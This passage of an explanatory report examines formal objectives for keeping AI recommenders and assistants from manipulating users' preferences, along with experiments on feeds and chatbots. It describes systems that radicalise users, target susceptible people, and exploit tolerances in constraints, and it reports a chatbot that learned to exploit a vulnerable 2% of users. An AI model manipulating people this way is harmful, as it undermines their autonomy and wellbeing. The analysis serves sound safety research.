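The constrained objective selects the default in all five examples, including the clickbait example, where the default is news. Carroll and colleagues consider all five results acceptable or roughly acceptable, but they warn that the objective may be too conservative to be practical because it might restrict a system to doing nothing or almost nothing.

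The table is weaker evidence for that warning than it looks. For the poet and for Charlie, real-time reward favours inaction even without the constraint, so adding the constraint loses no reward. In all five examples, every alternative to the default starts by changing the person's preferences, so none includes harmless help that the constraint could have allowed. The examples prove that the constraint can leave only inaction, but the research on how choices change preferences is better evidence of how often this would happen to a real assistant.

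### Allowing a small difference

An obvious response is to allow a small departure from the natural evolution. Total variation distance is a standard way to measure one:

d(π) = ½ Σ |P(ξ | π) − P(ξ | π₀)|, summed over all preference paths ξ

This is the share of probability that would have to move between paths to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. If the only two paths are taking up cycling and not taking it up, the route planner's distance is 0.001, so it passes with a tolerance of 1%.

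Large-scale manipulation also passes. Suppose a service has a million users, none of whom would become conspiracy theorists without it. It could turn 10,000 of them into conspiracy theorists and leave the other 990,000 as they would have been, which gives a distance of 0.01. If manipulation increases reward, a system that maximises reward will manipulate people as much as the rule allows, targeting those from whom it gains most. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to pick out the 2% of users it could exploit, which suggests that ordinary training can produce systems that find such people.

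Total variation distance also depends on how many people change, but not on how much they change. Suppose people's liking for coffee is scored from 0 to 100. If an assistant raises everyone from 60 to 61, the old and new distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. If it moves 1% of people from 0 to 100 and doesn't affect the rest, the distance is 0.01. A 1% tolerance therefore permits a drastic change in a few people but forbids a slight change in everyone, which ordinary help is likely to cause.

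A developer could instead multiply the share of people who change by how far they move. But a limit of one point on average still allows the system to move 1% of people by 100 points. Someone must also decide how far apart two preference states are, which is simple for a coffee scale and much harder for religion or politics.

With a stepwise baseline, the changes that a tolerance permits also add up over time. Suppose a system may permanently change each person's preferences with 1% probability at each step. After 100 steps, it will have changed about 63% of people (1 − 0.99^100). If the 1% limit applies to the population instead of to each person, the system can change a different 1% of users at each step and reach everyone by step 100. Keeping the total to 1% over 100 steps would require a limit of about 0.01% per person at each step, which is nearly as strict as exact equality.

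### Limits and prices

A developer who accepts some influence can limit it across the population, limit it for each person, or penalize the system for each person it influences. To compare these rules, suppose that 5,000 of a million users are especially susceptible. The system would gain 2,000 points for influencing one of them and 50 for influencing anyone else. Nobody's preferences would change if the system did nothing.

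| Rule | People influenced | Susceptible people among them | People influenced if all gains were 25 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 1% of the population | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| At most a 1% chance for each person | about 10,000 | about 50 | about 10,000 |
| Penalty of 1,000 points for each person | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

The population-wide limit leaves every susceptible person unprotected. The per-person limit doesn't reduce the total, but it prevents the system from concentrating on the people who are easiest to exploit. To enforce it, the developer has to forecast how each user would have developed, which is much harder than forecasting how the population as a whole would have.

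The penalty works best when influence brings small gains. It stops the system from influencing most users, and it doesn't let the system influence someone for a weak reason just because some allowance is left. But it also lets the system manipulate anyone if the gain exceeds the penalty. With gains 25 times larger, influencing an ordinary user is worth 1,250 points, so the system scores higher by influencing all million users despite the penalty. Gains can easily grow like this, since each extra step adds 90 points to what the system gains from influencing Bob.

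Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* and tested it on simulated users. A developer first lists some "safe shifts", which are preference changes that seem unlikely to be a problem, such as those that would occur if a recommender showed people random items. The penalty then depends on how far the changes caused by the actual recommender are from these safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues concede that any such list is incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on some safe policies.

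Their distance takes the items that a user chose and compares how engaging they are by her actual preferences with how engaging they would be by her safe preferences:

distance = Σ [engagement by actual preferences − engagement by safe preferences], averaged over what might happen

Unlike total variation distance, this distance gives more weight to changes that bring the recommender more engagement. It is negative if the changes make people enjoy the chosen items less. If a developer subtracts it from total engagement with a weight of 1, engagement under people's actual preferences cancels out, and the recommender is rewarded only for the engagement its choices would get under the safe preferences. The result is a different objective with no separate penalty term.

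### Scoring by the preferences people would have had

That objective is natural-shifts reward, which Carroll and colleagues considered in their 2024 comparison before they added the constraint. The system looks for the policy π that maximises:

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) ]

The actions and world states are those that occur under π, but each possible preference state, θ, counts in proportion to its probability at that step under inaction. The system can't raise its score by making people more enthusiastic, because their new ratings don't count.

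Natural-shifts reward permits all policies and only ranks them. It deals well with the cook whose tastes would have stayed narrow without the assistant. By those narrow tastes, giving her the Vietnamese recipe still scores 10 and discouraging her from trying other cuisines still subtracts 1, so the best plan is to give her the recipe and then leave her alone. The no-influence constraint forbids that plan and favors the one that includes the discouragement. Natural-shifts reward also protects Bob, because Bob as he would have remained under inaction rates every conspiracy theory at −100.

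It fails in the Writer's Curse, Carroll and colleagues' example of Derek, the would-be poet. Once he is a poet, Derek rates each step of that life at −10. The other numbers here are made up. Suppose that ambitious Derek values each step as a poet at 10, that both versions of him value each step of ordinary life at 0, and that becoming a poet takes one step.

| Policy over three steps | Scored by the preferences Derek would have had | Scored by the preferences Derek has |
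|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Keep encouraging him | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 − 10 − 10 = −20 |

Derek would have stayed ambitious under inaction, so the rule uses his ambitious preferences to evaluate every step, even though he no longer has them by the second. The assistant gains nothing from changing Derek's preferences, but the life he values most while ambitious is one that destroys his ambition. The rule removes one motive for changing preferences but still allows the assistant to change them in pursuit of another goal.

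The same thing happens with clickbait. With the numbers used earlier, a trusting user rates clickbait at 12 and news at 10. She would have stayed trusting under the default of news, so three pieces of clickbait score 36 and three news stories score 30. The actual user is disillusioned after the first piece and rates the three at 12, 1 and 1, but the system keeps serving her clickbait because it scores each piece by the preferences she would have had under the default.

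The rule has drawbacks even where it prevents harm. If a tutor gets a student to enjoy algebra, natural-shifts reward still scores later lessons by the preferences the student would have had without the tutor, when they would never have enjoyed it. The tutor therefore gets no credit for the enjoyment, even if the student is glad of it. Under the rule, the best policy is also to do nothing whenever the person, without the system's influence, would object to everything it could do. This is the case for Bob, and for Diana when she is tired and objects to her trainer's nudges.

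### Removing the gain that runs through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a robust part, for which a developer can specify a sensible reward, and a delicate part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. Preferences are its main example of delicate state. The system then maximises only those effects of its actions on reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

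To score a candidate action a, the developer picks a default action, ā, and predicts the preferences that the person would have from now on if the system took it. These are written Z_ā. The developer then works out how the rest of the world would respond to a, but substitutes Z_ā wherever preferences play a role:

score(a) = U(π, Z_ā, a; ε)

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards, and ε is the random factors, which are the same in both predictions. Up to a constant, the score is the causal effect of choosing a over ā along the permitted routes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive, as Everitt and colleagues define it, on preferences, because no route from its action to its reward runs through those preferences.

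Carroll and colleagues find the idea behind natural-shifts reward in the path-specific score, but the score is stricter in one respect. A man might want to be fit but hate running. If an app made him enjoy running, he would run every day and become fit. Natural-shifts reward counts his fitness, because he does become fit and would have valued being fit without the app's influence. The app is therefore rewarded for changing him. The path-specific score is based on a prediction in which he still hates running, so he stays at home and the app gains nothing.

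In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the developer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed when scoring the agent's actions, the short path counts as blocked whether or not the agent pushes, so the agent takes the long path.

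If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Its average reward rose to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because an agent shouldn't ignore changes that have already happened. But it can also cause harm when the change is to someone's preferences. A shopping assistant that had accidentally turned someone into a compulsive buyer could go on selling to her, since its next comparison would start from her new preferences.

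When every possible gain depends on changing preferences, this method doesn't strictly require inaction. If the long path didn't exist, pushing the person and standing still would both score 0, so the agent would have no reason to choose one over the other. A tutor rewarded only for making a student enjoy algebra would be in the same position and might do anything. The developer would have to add a rule that prefers inaction when scores are tied.

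### Side effects and the assumption of stability

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a simulated recommender borrowed from other researchers' earlier work. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and the recommender earned 1 point for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and came back more often. Users also became more interested in whatever kind of article they were shown, so the recommender could earn more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Training ran for 2,000 steps, during which the best of a group of recommenders regularly replaced the worst.

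The researchers treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They tried three ways of predicting what users' preferences would have been:

- **Policy baseline.** The preferences that a recommender choosing articles at random would have led to.
- **State baseline.** A simple rule under which each user's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step.
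- **Fixed state.** The preferences that users started with.

Averaged over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty developed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, because even a recommender that chose entirely at random caused some drift. An accurate one caused more because it repeatedly showed people the same topics.

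The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but that someone could use as a mallet without opening it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many sides and most can think for themselves. But the content that people find most interesting, given their present view of the world, might also radicalise them, they note, and a recommender would then radicalise people even with no incentive to do so.

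A single counterexample can show that a system of preferences is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove stability. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier proposals of this kind also assumed stability without acknowledging it. Their own simulation is a counterexample, although they built in the drift by assuming that people come to like whatever they see. How closely real people resemble these simulated users is an empirical question.

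Stability determines whether a path-specific score improves on the no-influence constraint. The cook's recipe and the radicalising article both change preferences as a side effect, which the path-specific score permits and the constraint forbids. If harmful side effects are rare, the score allows much useful help at little risk. If the most engaging content tends to be harmful, the score leaves the main problem unsolved.

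### A veto for every preference state

None of these rules tries to find influence that is good for someone. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to do so without deciding which of a person's preference states is the right one. It compares a policy with inaction from the point of view of every preference state that the person could reach. The expected total reward of a policy π, as judged by a single preference state θ throughout the run, is:

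EU_θ(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) | π ]

Two definitions make up the rule:

- **Unambiguous desirability (UD).** A policy π is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable preference state θ.
- **Pareto efficiency.** An unambiguously desirable policy π is Pareto efficient if no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good in the judgement of every preference state and better in the judgement of at least one.

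ParetoUD selects a policy that is both unambiguously desirable and Pareto efficient. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction to qualify. But inaction isn't Pareto efficient if another policy can benefit one preference state without harming any other.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can do nothing or persuade Taylor to take up either career. The ratings below are made up, but they follow the same order as in the original example.

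| Preference state | System does nothing | Taylor becomes a cook | Taylor becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The best career differs across the three preference states, but remaining stuck is the worst outcome under all of them. Persuading Taylor to become a cook and persuading Taylor to become a teacher are both unambiguously desirable, and neither is better than the other under all three states, so ParetoUD permits both. The no-influence constraint would leave Taylor stuck, provided it covers the state after the system's single action.

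ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the system should recommend. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule could divide the gains fairly among a person's possible selves. But some voting rules require comparing one self's ratings with another's, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, ParetoUD selects the default, so it is as cautious there as the no-influence constraint. By natural Bob's ratings, each conspiracy theory makes the run worse by 110 points, so his objection alone rules them all out. Similarly, the disillusioned poet would veto poetry. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only unambiguously desirable policy in many settings, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

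ParetoUD gives a veto to every reachable preference state, meaning any state that some policy gives a probability above zero, even if no sensible policy would lead there. Take the assistant that can help a user without affecting her preferences, which is worth 5 to her each time. The no-influence constraint permits this help. Now suppose the assistant could also irritate her for so long that she came to resent being helped and rated each act of help at −1. It never does this, but because the resentful state is reachable and rates help below inaction, only inaction passes. ParetoUD is therefore not simply a looser version of the no-influence constraint. The better a system is at changing people, the more preference states it has to satisfy, and the less it is allowed to do. That caution makes sense for a system that is likely to use its powers, but it also prevents a system from helping people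 because of powers it doesn't use.

Of the five examples in the table of optimal policies, Charlie's water is the only one where ParetoUD selects influence and the constraint forbids it, and the result is not reassuring. At first, Charlie drinks one unit a day, aims for two and rates this at −1. The assistant makes him anxious enough to aim for three, so he drinks two. The Charlie who aimed for two would rate that at 0, and the preference states with higher aims also prefer two units to one, so the influence counts as an improvement under all of them. But Charlie now aims for three and worries more about his health, and he rates his situation at −5.

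ParetoUD does not rule this out because each judge compares the policies using fixed preferences. All the judges can prefer the new outcome even though the system has turned the person into the judge who is least content with it. One can reply that −1 and −5 come from different selves, and that the point was to avoid comparing them. But Charlie's anxiety is bad either way. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and mark the result as hard to assess.

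*Constructive Alignment* instead asks developers to govern changes in preferences, noting that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately. It proposes that people's values should develop coherently and from sound knowledge, that people should endorse the changes on reflection, and that the process should empower them and include limits on manipulation. These conditions could allow a tutor to make a willing student enjoy algebra. Applying them is harder, because influenced Bob would also endorse what happened to him, so a test of endorsement has to specify whether to ask the influenced or the uninfluenced Bob, and when.

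## Estimating how preferences would have changed without the system

The no-influence constraint, the natural-shifts reward and the path-specific score all depend on a forecast of what people would want if the system followed some default policy. Nobody can observe this directly, so a developer has to infer from records of clicks, purchases and answers to questions what people want at each moment and how content changes what they want later. The developer then has to use those findings to predict preferences under the default policy, which it may never have run.

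### Inferring preferences from clicks

Carroll and colleagues developed a way to do this for recommender systems in their 2022 paper, which also proposed the penalty based on "safe shifts". At each step, the recommender shows a user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The user's preferences at step t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item is also a list of numbers, x. The item's value to the user is the dot product uₜ · x, which is higher when the item matches the user's preferences better.

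The method needs an assumption about how people choose, called a choice model. Theirs is:

P(the user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β uₜ · x)

The number β measures how consistently the user picks what she values. If β is 0, she picks at random from the slate, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the item she values most.

Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network uses a user's history to estimate probabilities for her next preferences, and the choice model turns these into probabilities for her next click. Training adjusts the network until its predicted clicks match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The records contain no preferences, so the clicks are the only check on the network's preference estimates.

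To forecast preferences under a new recommender, they extend the user's history one simulated step at a time. At each step, the network simulates the user's next preferences, the new recommender picks a slate, and the choice model simulates a click. They add the slate and the click to the history, which the network uses for the next step. Many such runs give a distribution over the user's preferences at any later time.

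The default in these forecasts is a recommender that shows random items. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the preferences of a person who could survey all available content and fully control how her tastes developed, but no data exist on such people. Showing random items at least removes the recommender's power to select, although it is still a choice of baseline.

A developer can also use the simulated users to train a recommender. In the penalised version, each item's total score is the sum of its engagement scores under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, her initial ones, and those she would have had with random slates. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally.

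### A test on simulated users

The method was tested on simulated users because no real dataset contains people's true preferences. In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. At each step, users move toward preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they currently like. β measures how consistently users choose, and it peaks at 1 near 80 degrees and at 4 near 270 degrees. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users' preferences toward those directions.

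The dataset had 10,000 histories of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of recommenders. The network was trained on 7,500 of them, and its predictions on the rest were nearly as good as those of an ideal observer who knew exactly how preferences change. This held even when the choice model was somewhat wrong. The network also forecast how the preferences of 1,000 users would develop under random slates, a policy absent from its training data. The forecasts resembled how those preferences actually developed.

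Carroll and colleagues then compared myopic recommenders, which aim only for the next click, with recommenders that plan ahead, with and without the penalty. The table shows total engagement over a run, calculated using the users' true preferences.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Planning ahead | Myopic, penalised | Planning ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences under this recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
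| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that plans ahead gets the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle. Its recommendations have negative value when judged by the preferences users would have had with random slates. The penalty largely prevents this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

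A real developer would have to use estimated preferences instead of true ones. The estimates put the penalised and unpenalised recommenders in the right order but got the size of the shifts wrong. The largest true gap between engagement by actual preferences and by random-slate preferences was 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, for the unpenalised recommender that plans ahead, and the learned model estimated it at 3.53. The smallest was 0.71, for the penalised version, and the model estimated it at 1.54. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing the less manipulative of two recommenders, but a constraint that requires equality needs the sizes to be right.

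The simulation also can't show how often real recommenders would manipulate people, because Carroll and colleagues designed its setting to reward manipulation. They warn that the results may not apply to real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world. In this work, "preference" means whatever explains a person's current click, which may differ greatly from what they want in the long run.

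The choice model also can't distinguish a stronger preference from more careful choosing. Suppose a listener picks jazz over opera 73% of the time, and a year later 88% of the time. In the formula above, β multiplied by the difference in value between jazz and opera has doubled. Either her preference for jazz has grown stronger, or her tastes are the same and she has become more careful about picking what she likes. Only the first is clearly a change of preference, but both produce the same clicks. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model tended to predict clicks less well, which can help a developer reject bad models but not decide between two models that predict the same clicks.

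Logged data may also contain too few long periods of inaction. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies' records come from policies varied enough for a network to generalise to new ones. But suppose a system does nothing at 10% of steps, chosen at random. Its records would contain many single steps of inaction, but only about one in ten billion ten-step sequences would consist entirely of inaction. To observe how people's preferences change over longer periods without the system's influence, a company has to deliberately keep the system from acting on some users.

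### Feeds without an algorithm

When Twitter began to personalise the order of posts in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada, it raised the reach of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and of Liberal politicians' tweets by 43%.

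These figures describe what people saw. Huszár and colleagues did not measure how it affected their opinions. But the design comes close to a baseline in which the system never acted, at least for the ranking algorithm, because the 1% had never had a personalised feed.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) removed a whole service instead, randomly assigning some participants to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These participants spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone, knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group and put a lower value on it. The lower value suggests that their preferences had changed as well as their habits, but it doesn't show what they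 would have wanted if they had never joined.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether switching an algorithm off reverses the effect of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid active US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people assigned to switch and people assigned to stay.

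| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant and none of those in the second are. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change detectably.

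Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Even on a chronological feed, those users would then have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. This may also explain why an earlier experiment, which replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election, found no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same problem with experiments that temporarily down-rank posts from a user's own political side, since the algorithm may already have shaped whom the user follows.

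The explanation is uncertain because the two columns describe different people. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed themselves were older and more educated on average. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control, could still explain part of it.

If the effect persists, the two kinds of experiment estimate different baselines. Switching an algorithm off shows what its present users would come to want if it did nothing from now on, which is the stepwise baseline. Withholding it from people who have never had it more closely approximates a baseline of inaction from the start. A company that only switched its algorithm off for some users could find no difference between them and the rest, and conclude that the algorithm had no influence, when it had already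 changed both groups.

Many field experiments don't include a condition without the system. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a large one that tested five new ways of ranking posts, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, against people's unaltered feeds. Because those feeds were already ranked, the comparison can show whether a new ranking is better than the existing one, but not what people would think with no ranking.

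The outcomes in these studies also vary in how closely they match preferences. Following an account is behaviour, and people follow accounts they dislike. Disapproval of the investigations into Trump is an attitude that rests partly on beliefs about the facts. A ranking of policy priorities is closer to a statement of what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues define the preference state broadly enough that a change in any of these attitudes may count as influence, but perhaps only the change in priorities would count under a narrower definition.

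### Trials with chatbots

For chatbots, the corresponding experiment would give some people a chatbot and others none, then measure what both groups wanted some time after the first group had stopped using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has part of this design. Participants used either a companion chatbot or word games, and 65 people in each group answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended. In the chatbot group, 14 (22%) had carried on with their task for at least a few days, compared with 40 (62%) in the word-game group. The chatbot was less habit-forming than the games, which evidently created a habit of their own. These figures measure continued use, which is behaviour rather than preference, and they don't show how either group compares with people given neither.

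*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring wants. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to produce versions that sought a personal relationship with the user to different degrees, and others that avoided one. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

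At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. These versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of liking from wanting, which psychologists also see in addiction. A developer who monitored only enjoyment would have concluded that the chatbot's effect was wearing off.

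The trial compares kinds of chatbot with each other. A second group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later, so it serves as a control with low exposure to AI rather than none.

The choice of control matters a great deal in the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). People recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The final analysis covered 944 people.

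After the conversations, demand for AI was about 25 points higher in the AI group than in the human group, mostly because talking to a human made people more willing to talk to a human again. The group sizes implied by the paper's statistical tests show that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI beforehand, so the AI group's preferences barely changed after five minutes with an AI. This comparison is rough because the before and after questions differed slightly. A third group that talked to nobody would have shown how much each kind of conversation changed preferences.

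Because people answered immediately after the conversation, Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. All of them used ChatGPT, so the study can show that the topic of conversation matters, but not how their preferences would have changed without a chatbot.

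*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports a much larger effect. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among active users than in a baseline-use group. This difference-in-differences estimate gives the effect of active use only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison is again between more AI use and less.

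### When people influence one another

Even with perfect randomisation, people without the system can be influenced by those who use it. The 1% of Twitter users with a chronological feed still saw posts that other users had found through the algorithm and shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the algorithm's effect.

The error can be large. Suppose 20% of people would be interested in politics if nobody had an algorithmic feed. Having a feed adds 10 percentage points to a person's chance of being interested, and living in a society where everyone else has one adds another 20. If 99% of people have the feed, about 50% of them are interested in politics, compared with about 40% of the remaining 1%. The experiment would show a difference of 10 points, even though the feed has raised interest among its users by 30.

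An experiment on a small group can also overestimate a system's effect on preferences. A fashion app might make people love a certain coat because few others have it. The experiment would find a strong effect on their taste, but the effect would vanish once everybody used the app.

A company can reduce the problem by randomising whole towns or groups of friends instead of individuals, so that more of the influence stays within each group. But this leaves far fewer units to compare, and towns also influence one another. If the service is used worldwide, the company cannot observe how preferences would have changed in a world without it.

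Researchers usually simulate what would have happened without the system. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a six-parameter model to how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Some parameters control what users see and others control how they respond, so the researchers could replace the algorithm with a chronological feed while keeping the response parameters fixed. When every simulated user had the chronological feed, attention spread over more accounts and audiences became less segregated in every month studied. Experiments that compare individual users aren't designed to detect such network-wide changes.

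The model takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, although they might well post differently if no algorithm rewarded them. It also describes retweets rather than preferences, so its output can't be compared with a preference path. It predicted each month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, except in March 2020, when COVID-19 hit Italy. A forecast of how preferences would naturally evolve has the same weakness, since its accuracy depends on events that nobody foresaw.

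### No detected difference is not equality

The constraint requires two distributions to be equal. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that they are, because data compatible with no difference may also be compatible with a large one. A small enough trial will usually give a non-significant result, whatever the system does.

Equivalence testing is designed to show that a difference is acceptably small. The researcher first chooses a margin, δ, the largest acceptable difference. The data must then rule out both a true difference of δ or more and one of −δ or less. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

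The X experiment illustrates this, though its researchers did not set such a margin. They combined all the questions on policies and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index 0.017 in the same direction, and the reported p-value of 0.453 implies a 90% interval from about −0.020 to 0.054. A full reversal would have been −0.12, so the data are strong evidence against one. With a margin of 0.1, switching the algorithm off would count as having no effect on the average index score. With a margin of 0.05, it would narrowly fail to meet that standard.

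No sample is large enough to show that an effect is exactly zero, so a developer can verify the constraint by experiment only if it allows some margin. Smaller margins require much larger samples. Suppose half the people in each group prefer jazz and the system has no effect. To have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 percentage point, a trial needs about 43,000 people in each group. With a margin of 0.1 points, it needs about 4.3 million in each group, more than twice the number of daily active accounts in Twitter's control group.

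The constraint covers whole preference paths rather than one preference measured once, so the researchers would have to survey the same people at every step and compare how common each path is in the two groups. A path that one person in 10,000 follows would appear about four times in a group of 43,000, which is too few to tell whether the system had doubled the path's frequency.

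## Whether the undisturbed course of preferences deserves protection

Even a perfect forecast of what people would want without a system doesn't explain why the system should leave them wanting exactly that. The reasons that Carroll and colleagues give for considering the no-influence constraint suggest an argument of this form:

- A person's own preferences should govern what a system does for them.
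- Preferences that the system produced cannot justify what it did to produce them.
- No formal test reliably separates good influence from bad.
- So the system should not influence people's preferences at all.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the preferences people would have had without the system are their own, and that ruling out good influence does less harm than letting some bad influence through.

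### A person's own preferences

The case for letting people's preferences govern is that a developer has no special authority over what users should want, and often has a commercial interest in what they do want. A man who spends every evening watching football may know that other people consider it a waste of time.

A person's preferences can conflict. Alice wanted her assistant to keep her away from fast food, but later wanted it to order some. Many fields resolve such conflicts by appealing to idealised preferences, roughly what someone would want after calm reflection, with full information and no pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues object in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that these conditions already express a preference about how to make up one's mind. Some people, for example, feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their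 lives.

Watching what people do doesn't settle the matter either. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour without making normative assumptions. If a woman buys a doughnut every morning, her purchases don't show whether she cares more about doughnuts than about her health, or cares more about her health but gives in.

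Respecting people's own preferences can also count against the constraint. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, to avoid missing out on mushroom dishes. A recipe app that served this wish would help its user acquire the taste. The constraint permits this only if the user would have been just as likely to acquire the taste, and just as soon, without the app.

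### Approval that the system produced

If Bob's satisfaction after being influenced could justify turning him into a conspiracy theorist, the same reasoning could justify any system that was good enough at manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about this in the literature on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein (2019) hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that this test fails when the nudge itself manipulates the person into approving, and proposed that the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his idea from single nudges to whole policies.

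Some changes in preferences are hard to judge beforehand. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that people have no basis for making self-changing decisions rationally, because such decisions also change the standards they would use to evaluate them. A student who finds poetry boring can't yet weigh what she would gain from loving it. If her later judgement is ignored, her teacher has to rely on her present opinion, even though she knows less about poetry now than she would then.

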